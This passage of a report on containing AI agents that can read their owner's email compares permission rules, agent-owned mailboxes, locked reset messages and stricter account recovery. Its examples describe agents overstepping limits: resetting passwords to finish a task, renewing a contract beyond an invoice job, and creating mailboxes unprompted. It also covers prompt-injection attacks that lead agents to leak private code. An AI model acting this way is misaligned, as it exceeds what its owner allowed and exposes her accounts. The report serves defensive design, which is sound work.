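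The rule gives much less protection when nobody has planted malicious instructions. An agent that can access private data and make changes complies with the rule as long as it reads only trusted text. Meta suggests letting a mail assistant of this kind process messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. But if the user also trusts companies she deals with, the agent can read their password-reset emails, and an overeager agent could reset a password to finish a job without breaking the rule. Meta presents the rule as a defence against the worst results of prompt injection and says it is not sufficient against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

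An agent without private data can also be more dangerous than it looks. A developer would classify an agent with only a new mailbox and a web browser as having no access to sensitive systems, but that classification was wrong while Meta's support tool was faulty.

### The conference trip under the Rule of Two

The trip that the user wants her agent to book involves all three properties, though not at every step.

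| Step | Untrustworthy input | Private data or accounts | Changes or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare trains and hotels | Yes | No | Yes, through web requests |
| Open the hotel account with an emailed code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book and pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the booking reference into the calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the later message about check-in | Yes | Yes | No |

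Meta works through a similar case, a travel assistant that searches the web and has its user's private information. Its designers keep the assistant within the rule by asking a person to confirm any action, such as a reservation or a deposit, and by letting it open only web addresses that a trusted source has supplied. For the conference trip, the user would have to confirm about four actions, involving the hotel account, the train, the hotel and the calendar, which seems tolerable. If the agent tried to set a new password for the cloud storage, it would have to ask her about that too, and she would presumably say no if she read the question. Meta acknowledges that people sometimes confirm such warnings blindly.

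To avoid the questions, she could divide the work into separate sessions. One session compares hotels and has no access to her accounts. Another reads the mail after the booking and reports the check-in time, but cannot change or send anything. These two sessions comply with the rule and need no supervision.

The sign-up code cannot go into either of them, because it is in an inbox that strangers can also write to and it has to reach the hotel's website. An agent resetting a password would also carry a code from the inbox to a website, and a rule about general properties cannot distinguish the two tasks. The user therefore has to carry the code herself, approve the step, or rely on a mail tool that releases only the hotel's code.

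### When the order of actions matters

A combination rule can block a lot of harmless work if it applies before the agent acts. One rule that Noyan tested forbids web requests to an agent that can also read uploaded files. When the rules ran after a classifier that granted permissions, they never triggered, because the classifier rarely granted both halves of a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it, and applied the rules to everything a department may use. The rules cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both halves of the forbidden pair.

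Checking what the agent has already done avoids most of this. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, describe a system that lets an agent read sensitive files and use the network, but closes outgoing connections once the agent has read such a file. In simplified form, for a sensitive file f and an outgoing connection c,

Read(f) at time t ⇒ □ ¬Write(c)

where □ means "from then on" and ¬ means "not". A rule that ignores order would have to forbid either the file or the network from the start, even for an agent that never opens the file. Lu and colleagues enforce their rules outside the agent, by intercepting its requests to the operating system, and assume that the agent will turn malicious sooner or later.

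Under such a rule, the agent could compare hotels online in the morning and read the mail in the afternoon. The sign-up code is still a problem because the agent has to read the mail and then use the network.

ClawLess also has a permission called "Visible", which lets an agent use a credential without reading it, much as 1Password does for Claude in Chrome. The agent can still do anything the login allows, so the user has to decide where the agent may use the credential.

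### Permissions on lease

The proposal for elastic least privilege combines task-based permissions with a rule about combinations. An agent starts with a small baseline and can lease further permissions, within limits that its owner has set. Leases expire, and the agent pays for them from a budget that refills over time. The Rule of Two serves as a ceiling that no budget can buy off. The cost per minute of the leased permissions is

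ρ = s · Σ h·w

The sum runs over the leased permissions. The weight w might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

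The agent can see these prices when it plans. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* simulates a programming agent that has to repair a failing build. The agent leases permission to read the code, asks for permission to write once it knows what is wrong, and returns both when it has finished. This costs 93 units, and the agent can write to the code for six minutes. Asking for both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset would have cost 240 units.

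In a second simulation, a planted instruction directs the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for another, and it loses access to all eight when the budget runs out. The budget limits how much the agent can collect, while the ceiling prevents publication. The ceiling still prevents it after the eight leases have ended, because the system keeps a record that the session has contained private data.

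With the example's figures, the budget would do almost nothing to protect a mailbox. Reading has a weight of 1, and a mailbox contains both private data and strangers' text, so s is 3 and the lease uses 3 units a minute. The penalty for repeated requests would raise that rate only to about 3.25, and the budget refills at 5 units a minute, so an agent could renew the lease every hour indefinitely. An agent can also read a reset code in a few seconds. The paper accepts that its budget limits exposure but not harm, and recommends putting anything irreversible under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

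The ceiling would stop the reset, provided the system also controls the agent's browser. Once the agent has opened the mailbox, it cannot change anything on another site for the rest of the session. It also could not enter the hotel's code unless the owner made an exception.

So far the proposal is only a model, and nobody has tested whether agents would respond to the prices. The paper cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Those agents might choose better if they could see the price of the extra power, or they might ignore it.

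### Permissions spread over several agents

A company with many agents has a further difficulty, because one agent's permissions can combine with another's. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes a way to search for such combinations before anything goes wrong. It arranges the company's resources in a tree, with departments as branches and single resources as leaves, and defines the distance between actions on two different resources as

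d = F · 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Two files in one team's folder are close together, while a payment system and a software signing key are far apart.

The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if their permissions differ enough and the first can either write something the second reads or exchange messages with it. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it and the agents along its arrows can do. This is close to Miller's idea of authority, with the cautious assumption that an agent can make full use of any agent it can influence.

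In the paper's example, one agent handles wire transfers and writes to a queue of signing requests, and another reads the queue and has access to the contents list of a software release. Finance and Engineering separate one level below the top of the tree, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is about 0.22, which just reaches the example's threshold for an arrow. Each agent stays well below its own limit of 0.5, so reviewing either one alone would reveal nothing wrong. But entries in the queue can authorise access to the release, so the first agent can both influence the second and approve what it does, and the method flags the pair.

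The method would help less with a mailbox, because any two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so reading a hotel confirmation and reading a password reset look identical. An analyst could record separately that the mailbox controls access to other accounts, but only if she already knew which ones. The paper describes the method as a screening tool that marks arrangements for review, and leaves testing its accuracy to future work.

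### Refusals, interruptions and unclear tasks

In the test of task-based permissions, the classifier withheld a necessary permission in 21 of 100 tasks. At that rate, someone who gave an agent five tasks a day would see about one stall each day. With so few tasks tested, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. No setting met both conditions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples instead of training, withheld a necessary permission in only 11 tasks, but it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42, compared with 23 for the trained classifier at the same thresholds.

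Each stalled task either fails or interrupts the user with a request for more access. The elastic proposal would combine these requests into one question. In its simulated attack, the owner would see a single request for 22 private repositories during a job that only involved summarising issues, which most people would probably notice. But a request for the mailbox during a hotel booking looks normal, and the user would be right to approve it.

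OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns, as Microsoft does, that strict controls drive people to unapproved tools. It also illustrates how hard it can be to say what a task includes. In its example, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew the company's expiring subscription to a document-signing service so that it can keep processing them. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's permissions. OpenAI considers the renewal outside the task because it commits the company to a contract, and would require independent approval for it. A classifier given only the words "process the invoices" would have granted the permission to pay.

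It is similarly unclear when the conference trip task ends. The agent books the hotel on Monday, the system withdraws its permissions, and on Tuesday the hotel emails to say that check-in has moved to four o'clock. The agent can't see that email unless it still has access to the mailbox. The user could give it a second task, to watch for changes until she travels, but that would require mailbox access for weeks. With a few trips and deliveries under way at once, the agent would have access nearly all the time.

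Under the elastic proposal, if an agent leases the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. The paper says that frequent leasing shows the agent needs the permission, not that holding it permanently is safe, and it leaves the decision to the owner. For a personal assistant, mailbox access would probably be among the first permissions to come up for review.

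## Changing the mailbox and the reset: separate agent accounts, protected messages and stronger recovery

Permission schemes limit what an agent may do with an existing mailbox. The alternative is to change the mailbox, or the resets sent to it, so that reading the mail gives access to fewer accounts. Several products and proposals do this, and they differ in which route they remove from the access graph and who bears the burden.

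### A mailbox of the agent's own

The simplest change is to give the agent its own address. Hall (2026) reports in *Grok Bot just got its own email address* that SpaceX's personal agent, Grok Bot, got one on 9 October 2026 for signing up for services, contacting businesses and arranging appointments. The Next Web's *AgentMail raises $6M to give AI agents their own email inboxes* (2026) describes a service, launched in August 2025, that lets a program create an inbox with a single request. Nylas, which sells similar mailboxes, says the hard part of signing an agent up for a service is receiving the verification email without routing it through a person's inbox.

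Giving the agent its own mailbox suits the conference trip better than any of the permission schemes. The agent opens the hotel account with its own address, where it receives the sign-up code, the booking reference and the later message about check-in. Password resets for the user's cloud storage and shopping accounts still go to her main mailbox, which the agent never opens. Someone with access to that mailbox could still reset those accounts, but the agent no longer starts with that access.

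A separate mailbox makes the agent less useful for tasks that involve the owner's existing mail. The agent can't tidy her inbox, look up the conference dates in her invitation, or use the old hotel account where she collects points if that account sends its codes to her. She can forward the invitation by hand, but if she tires of that and forwards everything automatically, the agent will also receive her reset messages. Naming the agent's address as the backup for one of her own accounts would also let the agent reset that account again.

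The agent's mailbox then becomes a hub itself as the agent creates accounts, because it receives the resets for all of them. After a year that could mean dozens of accounts, some with a saved card and a home address. The Next Web reports that AgentMail's chief executive, Haakam Aujla, said an agent with an address can use "essentially any software service that already exists", which makes the address useful but also makes its mailbox a hub. Inkbox, a similar service, adds a phone number because its founders found that their web agents needed an emailed code or a second-factor code at every login, according to Y Combinator's *Give your AI agents email, phone, iMessage and an internet address*. An intruder who took over an agent's identity on such a service would receive both kinds of code for most of the agent's accounts.

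Strangers can write to the new address too. Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, notes that MachineMail, launched that November, scores each message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. He takes this as an admission of how exposed an agent's inbox is. A separate mailbox limits what an attacker can reach by deceiving the agent, provided the agent has no other way into the owner's accounts, but it doesn't make the agent harder to deceive.

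If the owner cancels the service and the provider doesn't permanently retire old addresses, somebody else could register the agent's address and receive its password resets, as happened with the lapsed Hotmail address in the Twitter case.

Agents can also get mailboxes without anyone deciding that they should. Aujla reports in *We've raised $6M to build the first email inboxes for AI agents* that some agents found AgentMail through a web search and created inboxes with no developer involved. The company has since built a sign-up page for them. The agent first receives an inbox and a restricted key, then emails its owner, who can verify it by replying. Until then, it can send only ten messages a day. The cap guards against spam but doesn't stop the agent from receiving codes. Even if a user denies her agent every mailbox, it may still be able to create one if it can browse the web. A new mailbox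 adds a node to the access graph, so a containment rule has to cover mailbox creation separately.

Employers can go further and give the agent an identity that has no password. Agent identities in Microsoft's system have no credentials of their own and don't use passwords, texted codes, passkeys or authenticator apps. They log in with credentials issued by another part of the system, so an emailed reset has no password to replace. Microsoft also offers a fuller version, an agent's user account, which can have a mailbox and chat access like an employee's. Microsoft contrasts this with an agent that acts on behalf of a logged-in person. The difference matters at the IT desk because a request from such an account would come from the agent and, apparently, not from the employee it works for.

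But an administrator can add an agent's user account to security groups, just like a person's, and the agent then gets the access those groups have. At most of SpecterOps' customers, even membership in the group of all ordinary users would have given the agent a path to the most sensitive tier.

Separate accounts make it easier to stop one agent. Zoho's AgentInbox gives each agent its own mailbox, audit trail and keys that the company can revoke individually, according to *AgentInbox for AI email automation* (Foroudian, 2026). If an agent shares an employee's mailbox, the company may have to disconnect the employee too in order to stop the agent, and the log may not show which of them sent a message.

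### Locking the reset message

An agent that has to work in its owner's mailbox needs a different remedy. In the same 2018 paper that measured how many sites rely on email, Li and colleagues proposed Secure Email Account Recovery, or SEAR, which leaves ordinary mail alone and asks for a second proof only when someone opens a reset message. It works as follows:

1. The website marks the reset email with a short label in its header, the part of a message that carries technical information.
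2. The mail provider recognises the label and checks the message's cryptographic signature, which shows that the email came from the website's own domain.
3. The provider keeps the contents of the message and puts a link containing a random token into the mailbox instead.
4. When the owner follows the link, the provider asks for a second proof, such as a code sent to her phone.
5. If the proof is correct, the provider shows the original message on a web page, and she resets the password from there.

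The third step is needed because mail programs such as Outlook or Thunderbird download all the messages in a mailbox, and the standard protocols provide no way to require an extra proof for just one of them. The provider therefore has to keep the contents of a protected message out of the mailbox. An agent that forwards the message to a stranger, as in one of Willison's examples, then forwards only a link to a locked page.

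In the access graph, SEAR replaces one route with a stricter one:

{mailbox} → account   becomes   {mailbox, second proof} → account

The sign-up code for a new hotel account is not a recovery message, so it carries no label and arrives as usual. The agent can create the hotel account but not reset the cloud storage password. Unlike the Rule of Two, SEAR can distinguish these two actions, because the operator of the website that sends the message knows its purpose.

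The inconvenience seems small. Li and colleagues looked at several everyday mailboxes and roughly estimated that recovery messages make up 0.4% of all mail. At that rate, somebody who receives 50 emails a day would need to give the extra proof about once every five days, or less often if they leave some recovery messages unread. Li and colleagues' working prototype, a modified open-source mail server, used as little as 20 bytes to store each token. Users also give their phone number only to the mail provider, not to every website.

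SEAR's weakness is that it locks a reset only if both the website and the mail provider take part. Otherwise, the reset arrives as a normal email. That makes SEAR easy to introduce gradually, but during the transition some of the owner's resets will be locked and others won't, and she can't easily tell which before she requests them. If eleven of her twelve important accounts send labelled messages, an agent in the mailbox can still get into the twelfth.

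The label also covers only recovery, so other emailed codes, such as those for Circle's wallet, would need labels too. The owner would then have to prove her identity much more often, and the low estimate of 0.4% would no longer apply. A texted code doesn't help much as the second proof if the agent works on a laptop that displays the phone's messages. A fingerprint on the phone itself would be better.

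Android 15, which Google released in 2024, hides one-time codes in notifications from most apps that have permission to read notifications. The operating system recognises the codes itself, so websites do not have to label them. A mail provider could similarly scan for reset messages without waiting for thousands of websites to label theirs. Scanning would miss some resets with unusual wording and lock some harmless messages, errors that labels avoid when senders apply them correctly. Android's protection applies only to notifications, so it does not cover a reset email that an agent opens in a browser.

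### Logging in without seeing the password

When an agent needs access to an account its owner already has, the owner can have a password manager log it in instead of giving it the password or letting it reset the password by email. 1Password first offered this in October 2025, for agents running in Browserbase's cloud browsers, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password tackles AI credential risks with new Secure Agentic Autofill integration* (2025). A version for Claude followed in July 2026. On 22 October, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which is meant to work with agents from Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and others as well. At launch, its product page still had a waiting list for people whose agent was not ready.

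In the procedure 1Password describes for Claude, the agent asks for a credential at a login page and can attach a short reason. 1Password treats everything in the request as unverified and shows it to the owner in its own desktop app, where she can approve it, choose a different login or refuse. If she approves, the agent stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. If it did not, 1Password clears the fields before the agent looks again. The agent learns the login's title, username and website, but never the password.

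This keeps the password from the agent, so the agent can't repeat it to a stranger or try it at another site. 1Password also fills a login only on the website saved with it, so a fake hotel page won't get the login even if it fools the agent. The drawback is that the owner is interrupted and has to be there to confirm. Anthropic says she does so with a fingerprint or face scan each time Claude needs a login during a task. She may take these requests more seriously than Claude Code users take permission prompts, which they mostly approve, because there are fewer requests and each names an account.

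1Password says its guarantees do not cover "the agent's behavior once a session exists", and it lists this among its accepted risks. Once logged in to a shop account, the agent may be able to read the order history, buy something with a saved card, or change the email address that receives resets, depending on what the shop asks it to confirm.

1Password discards its temporary copy of the login when the agent reports that it has finished, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most. But that limit applies only to the copy. Each website has its own limit on how long a visitor stays logged in, and for many it is weeks.

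If the login she approves is for her webmail, hiding the password protects very little. The agent doesn't learn the mailbox password, but it can read the password reset emails for her other accounts. It can also bypass 1Password by resetting a shop password through email. The agent then chooses the new password and therefore knows it, and no approval request appears. So hidden logins work best for an agent that stays out of the main mailbox.

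### Recovery that asks for more than an email

Websites could close the route on their side by no longer restoring an account to whoever reads the email. The *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets for federal agencies and revised in 2025, forbid sending second-factor codes by email, partly because a password alone may be enough to open a mailbox. They still allow emailed recovery codes, valid for at most 24 hours, but such a code is not enough to recover an account that requires two factors to log in. The customer must also provide either a second recovery code obtained in a different way, such as one she saved when she opened the account, or one of her remaining factors. Otherwise, she has to prove her identity again.

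In the notation used for the website surveys, with E for access to email and R for a saved recovery code, the stricter rule changes

X ⇐ E   to   X ⇐ E ∧ R

An agent that can read the mail then cannot complete the reset unless it also finds the code. Shops and social networks do not have to follow NIST's guidelines, and an account that needs only one factor can still be recovered with one emailed code.

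Some large services use risk-based recovery, in which the website compares the browser, network address and similar details with earlier logins and asks for more proof if the request looks unusual. Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues tested five services in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) and found risk-based recovery at Google, LinkedIn and Amazon, but not at Dropbox or the games shop GOG.

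Researchers set up four Google accounts between October 2021 and March 2022 and tried to recover them from familiar and unfamiliar browsers and network addresses. One account had a recovery email address and no second factor. From a familiar browser and network address, confirmation by email was enough. From an unfamiliar browser, Google first asked for an old password, but the researchers could skip the question. An owner whose phone was logged in only had to press a button on it when recovering the account from a familiar setting. In an unfamiliar setting, she also had to pick out the number that Google displayed on the recovery page.

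The browser made a larger difference for accounts with a texted code as the second factor. Büttner and colleagues pretended to have lost access to the account's email. From a familiar browser, they could use a code sent to the phone to register a new email address. Google warned the owner over the next 48 hours, then sent a reset to the new address. Recovery failed from an unfamiliar browser.

For the other services, the researchers logged in to each test account more than twenty times over about six weeks to build a record of normal use. They then started a recovery through Tor, a browser that conceals the user's location. LinkedIn added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle intended to tell people from programs, for every account. Amazon added one for a single account and otherwise treated the Tor requests like ordinary ones. After the puzzle, both services still emailed the usual code, so anyone who could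 solve the puzzle and read the mailbox could recover the account.

These checks help against a stranger with a stolen mailbox password but do much less against an agent that uses its owner's browser and home network. Google would have given such an agent the easier procedure in every case. If the agent could also read the owner's text messages, it could have had a new address added to her Google account without access to her mail, unless she noticed the warnings within two days. Five services are too few to show how common these checks are. Google's procedure also changed from one day to the next during the study, so its current rules may well be different.

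Passkeys strengthen the login but leave recovery as it was. A passkey works only on the site that created it, so nobody can guess it or get it with a fake login page. But people lose phones, and a site that accepts passkeys needs some procedure for a customer who has lost hers. Suppose the site emails her a link with which she can register a new one. With K for a passkey that the site accepts,

X ⇐ K

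K ⇐ E

and substituting E for K gives X ⇐ E. Whoever reads the email can register a passkey of their own, and the account is as easy to get into as the mailbox. The old passkey is as strong as ever, but an intruder has no need of it. Büttner and colleagues state the general rule, that recovery weaker than the normal login puts the whole account at risk. A second passkey on another device would give the owner a way back that does not pass through her inbox, but the site also has to withdraw the emailed link.

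### Why sites keep the emailed reset

Websites have good reasons to leave that link in place. Li and colleagues point out that email recovery is easy to set up and convenient for customers, since one mailbox serves any number of accounts. It also passes responsibility for security to the mail provider. A shop can say the customer should have protected her mail if an intruder gets in through the mailbox, but she will blame the shop if it has no way to let her back in.

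A small calculation shows what a site loses with either choice. Suppose each recovery method fails 10% of the times the owner needs it, an outsider has a 1% chance of being able to use each one, and the methods fail independently.

| Recovery methods | Owner locked out | Outsider gets in |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 1% |
| Two, either of which is enough | 1% | About 2% |
| Two, both of which are required | 19% | 0.01% |

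Accepting either of two recovery methods, instead of only one, makes lockout ten times rarer but doubles the risk of a takeover, a tradeoff most shops would accept. Requiring both methods nearly eliminates takeovers but locks out almost one owner in five. An agent that can already read the mail gets in every time if email is the only method or one of two alternatives, and 1% of the time if email and a second method are both required. These percentages are invented, and they matter less than the direction of the effect. Every change that keeps the agent out also makes it harder for the owner to get back in.

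The best evidence on how often owners fail at account recovery comes from Tuta, an encrypted mail provider that removed the emailed reset. Tuta can't read its customers' mailboxes, so it can't restore them. Customers get a 64-character recovery code when they sign up, and anyone who loses both the password and the code loses the mail. Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues (2024), in *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes*, surveyed 281 Tuta users and analysed 196 recovery discussions in its Reddit support forum. One member of the team works for Tuta's parent company.

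Only 29 of the 281 participants had tried to recover their account. Twenty succeeded and seven lost the account, two of whom said they had entered the code but it had not worked. The numbers are small and probably too favourable, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues recruited people through Tuta's newsletter, which someone locked out of the mailbox would not receive. Tuta's customers are also more interested in security than most people.

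The forum discussions show how the failures happen. In 53 discussions the user had lost the password, in 48 the recovery code, and in 37 both. (The overlap doesn't measure how often people lose the two together, because anyone who still had a working code had no reason to ask for help.) Some had lost the code in a factory reset or when a hard drive broke. In another 31 discussions the user had a code that did not work, in one case because the user had confused the digit 1 with a capital I. Seventeen users were still logged in on some device and hoped this would let them back in, but it did not.

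The survey participants mostly ranked the recovery code first or second for security, but they considered email recovery the easiest to use. About two thirds said privacy mattered more to them than the risk of permanently losing access. Even so, 49 of these unusually careful people wanted Tuta to add email recovery. A shop that required recovery codes would probably meet much more resistance from ordinary customers.

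Whether the code keeps an agent out depends on where its owner stores it. Of the 229 participants who knew about the code, 78 stored it in a password manager, 29 in a file or photo, and nine online. An agent on the owner's computer might be able to find a code stored in a file, in a photo or online, which would add it to the agent's reachable set. Software can't reach the copies that 32 participants wrote by hand and 25 printed. Only 34 had more than one copy or used more than one method.

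A user who wants an agent in her main mailbox does not have to take this risk with every account. Where the sites allow it, she could turn off email recovery for her cloud storage and work account, keep their recovery codes on paper, and leave email recovery on for shops and newspapers. Her employer can probably restore the work account in person. For the cloud storage, she would depend on her phone and the paper codes, and if she lost both while moving to a new flat, she would lose her photographs.
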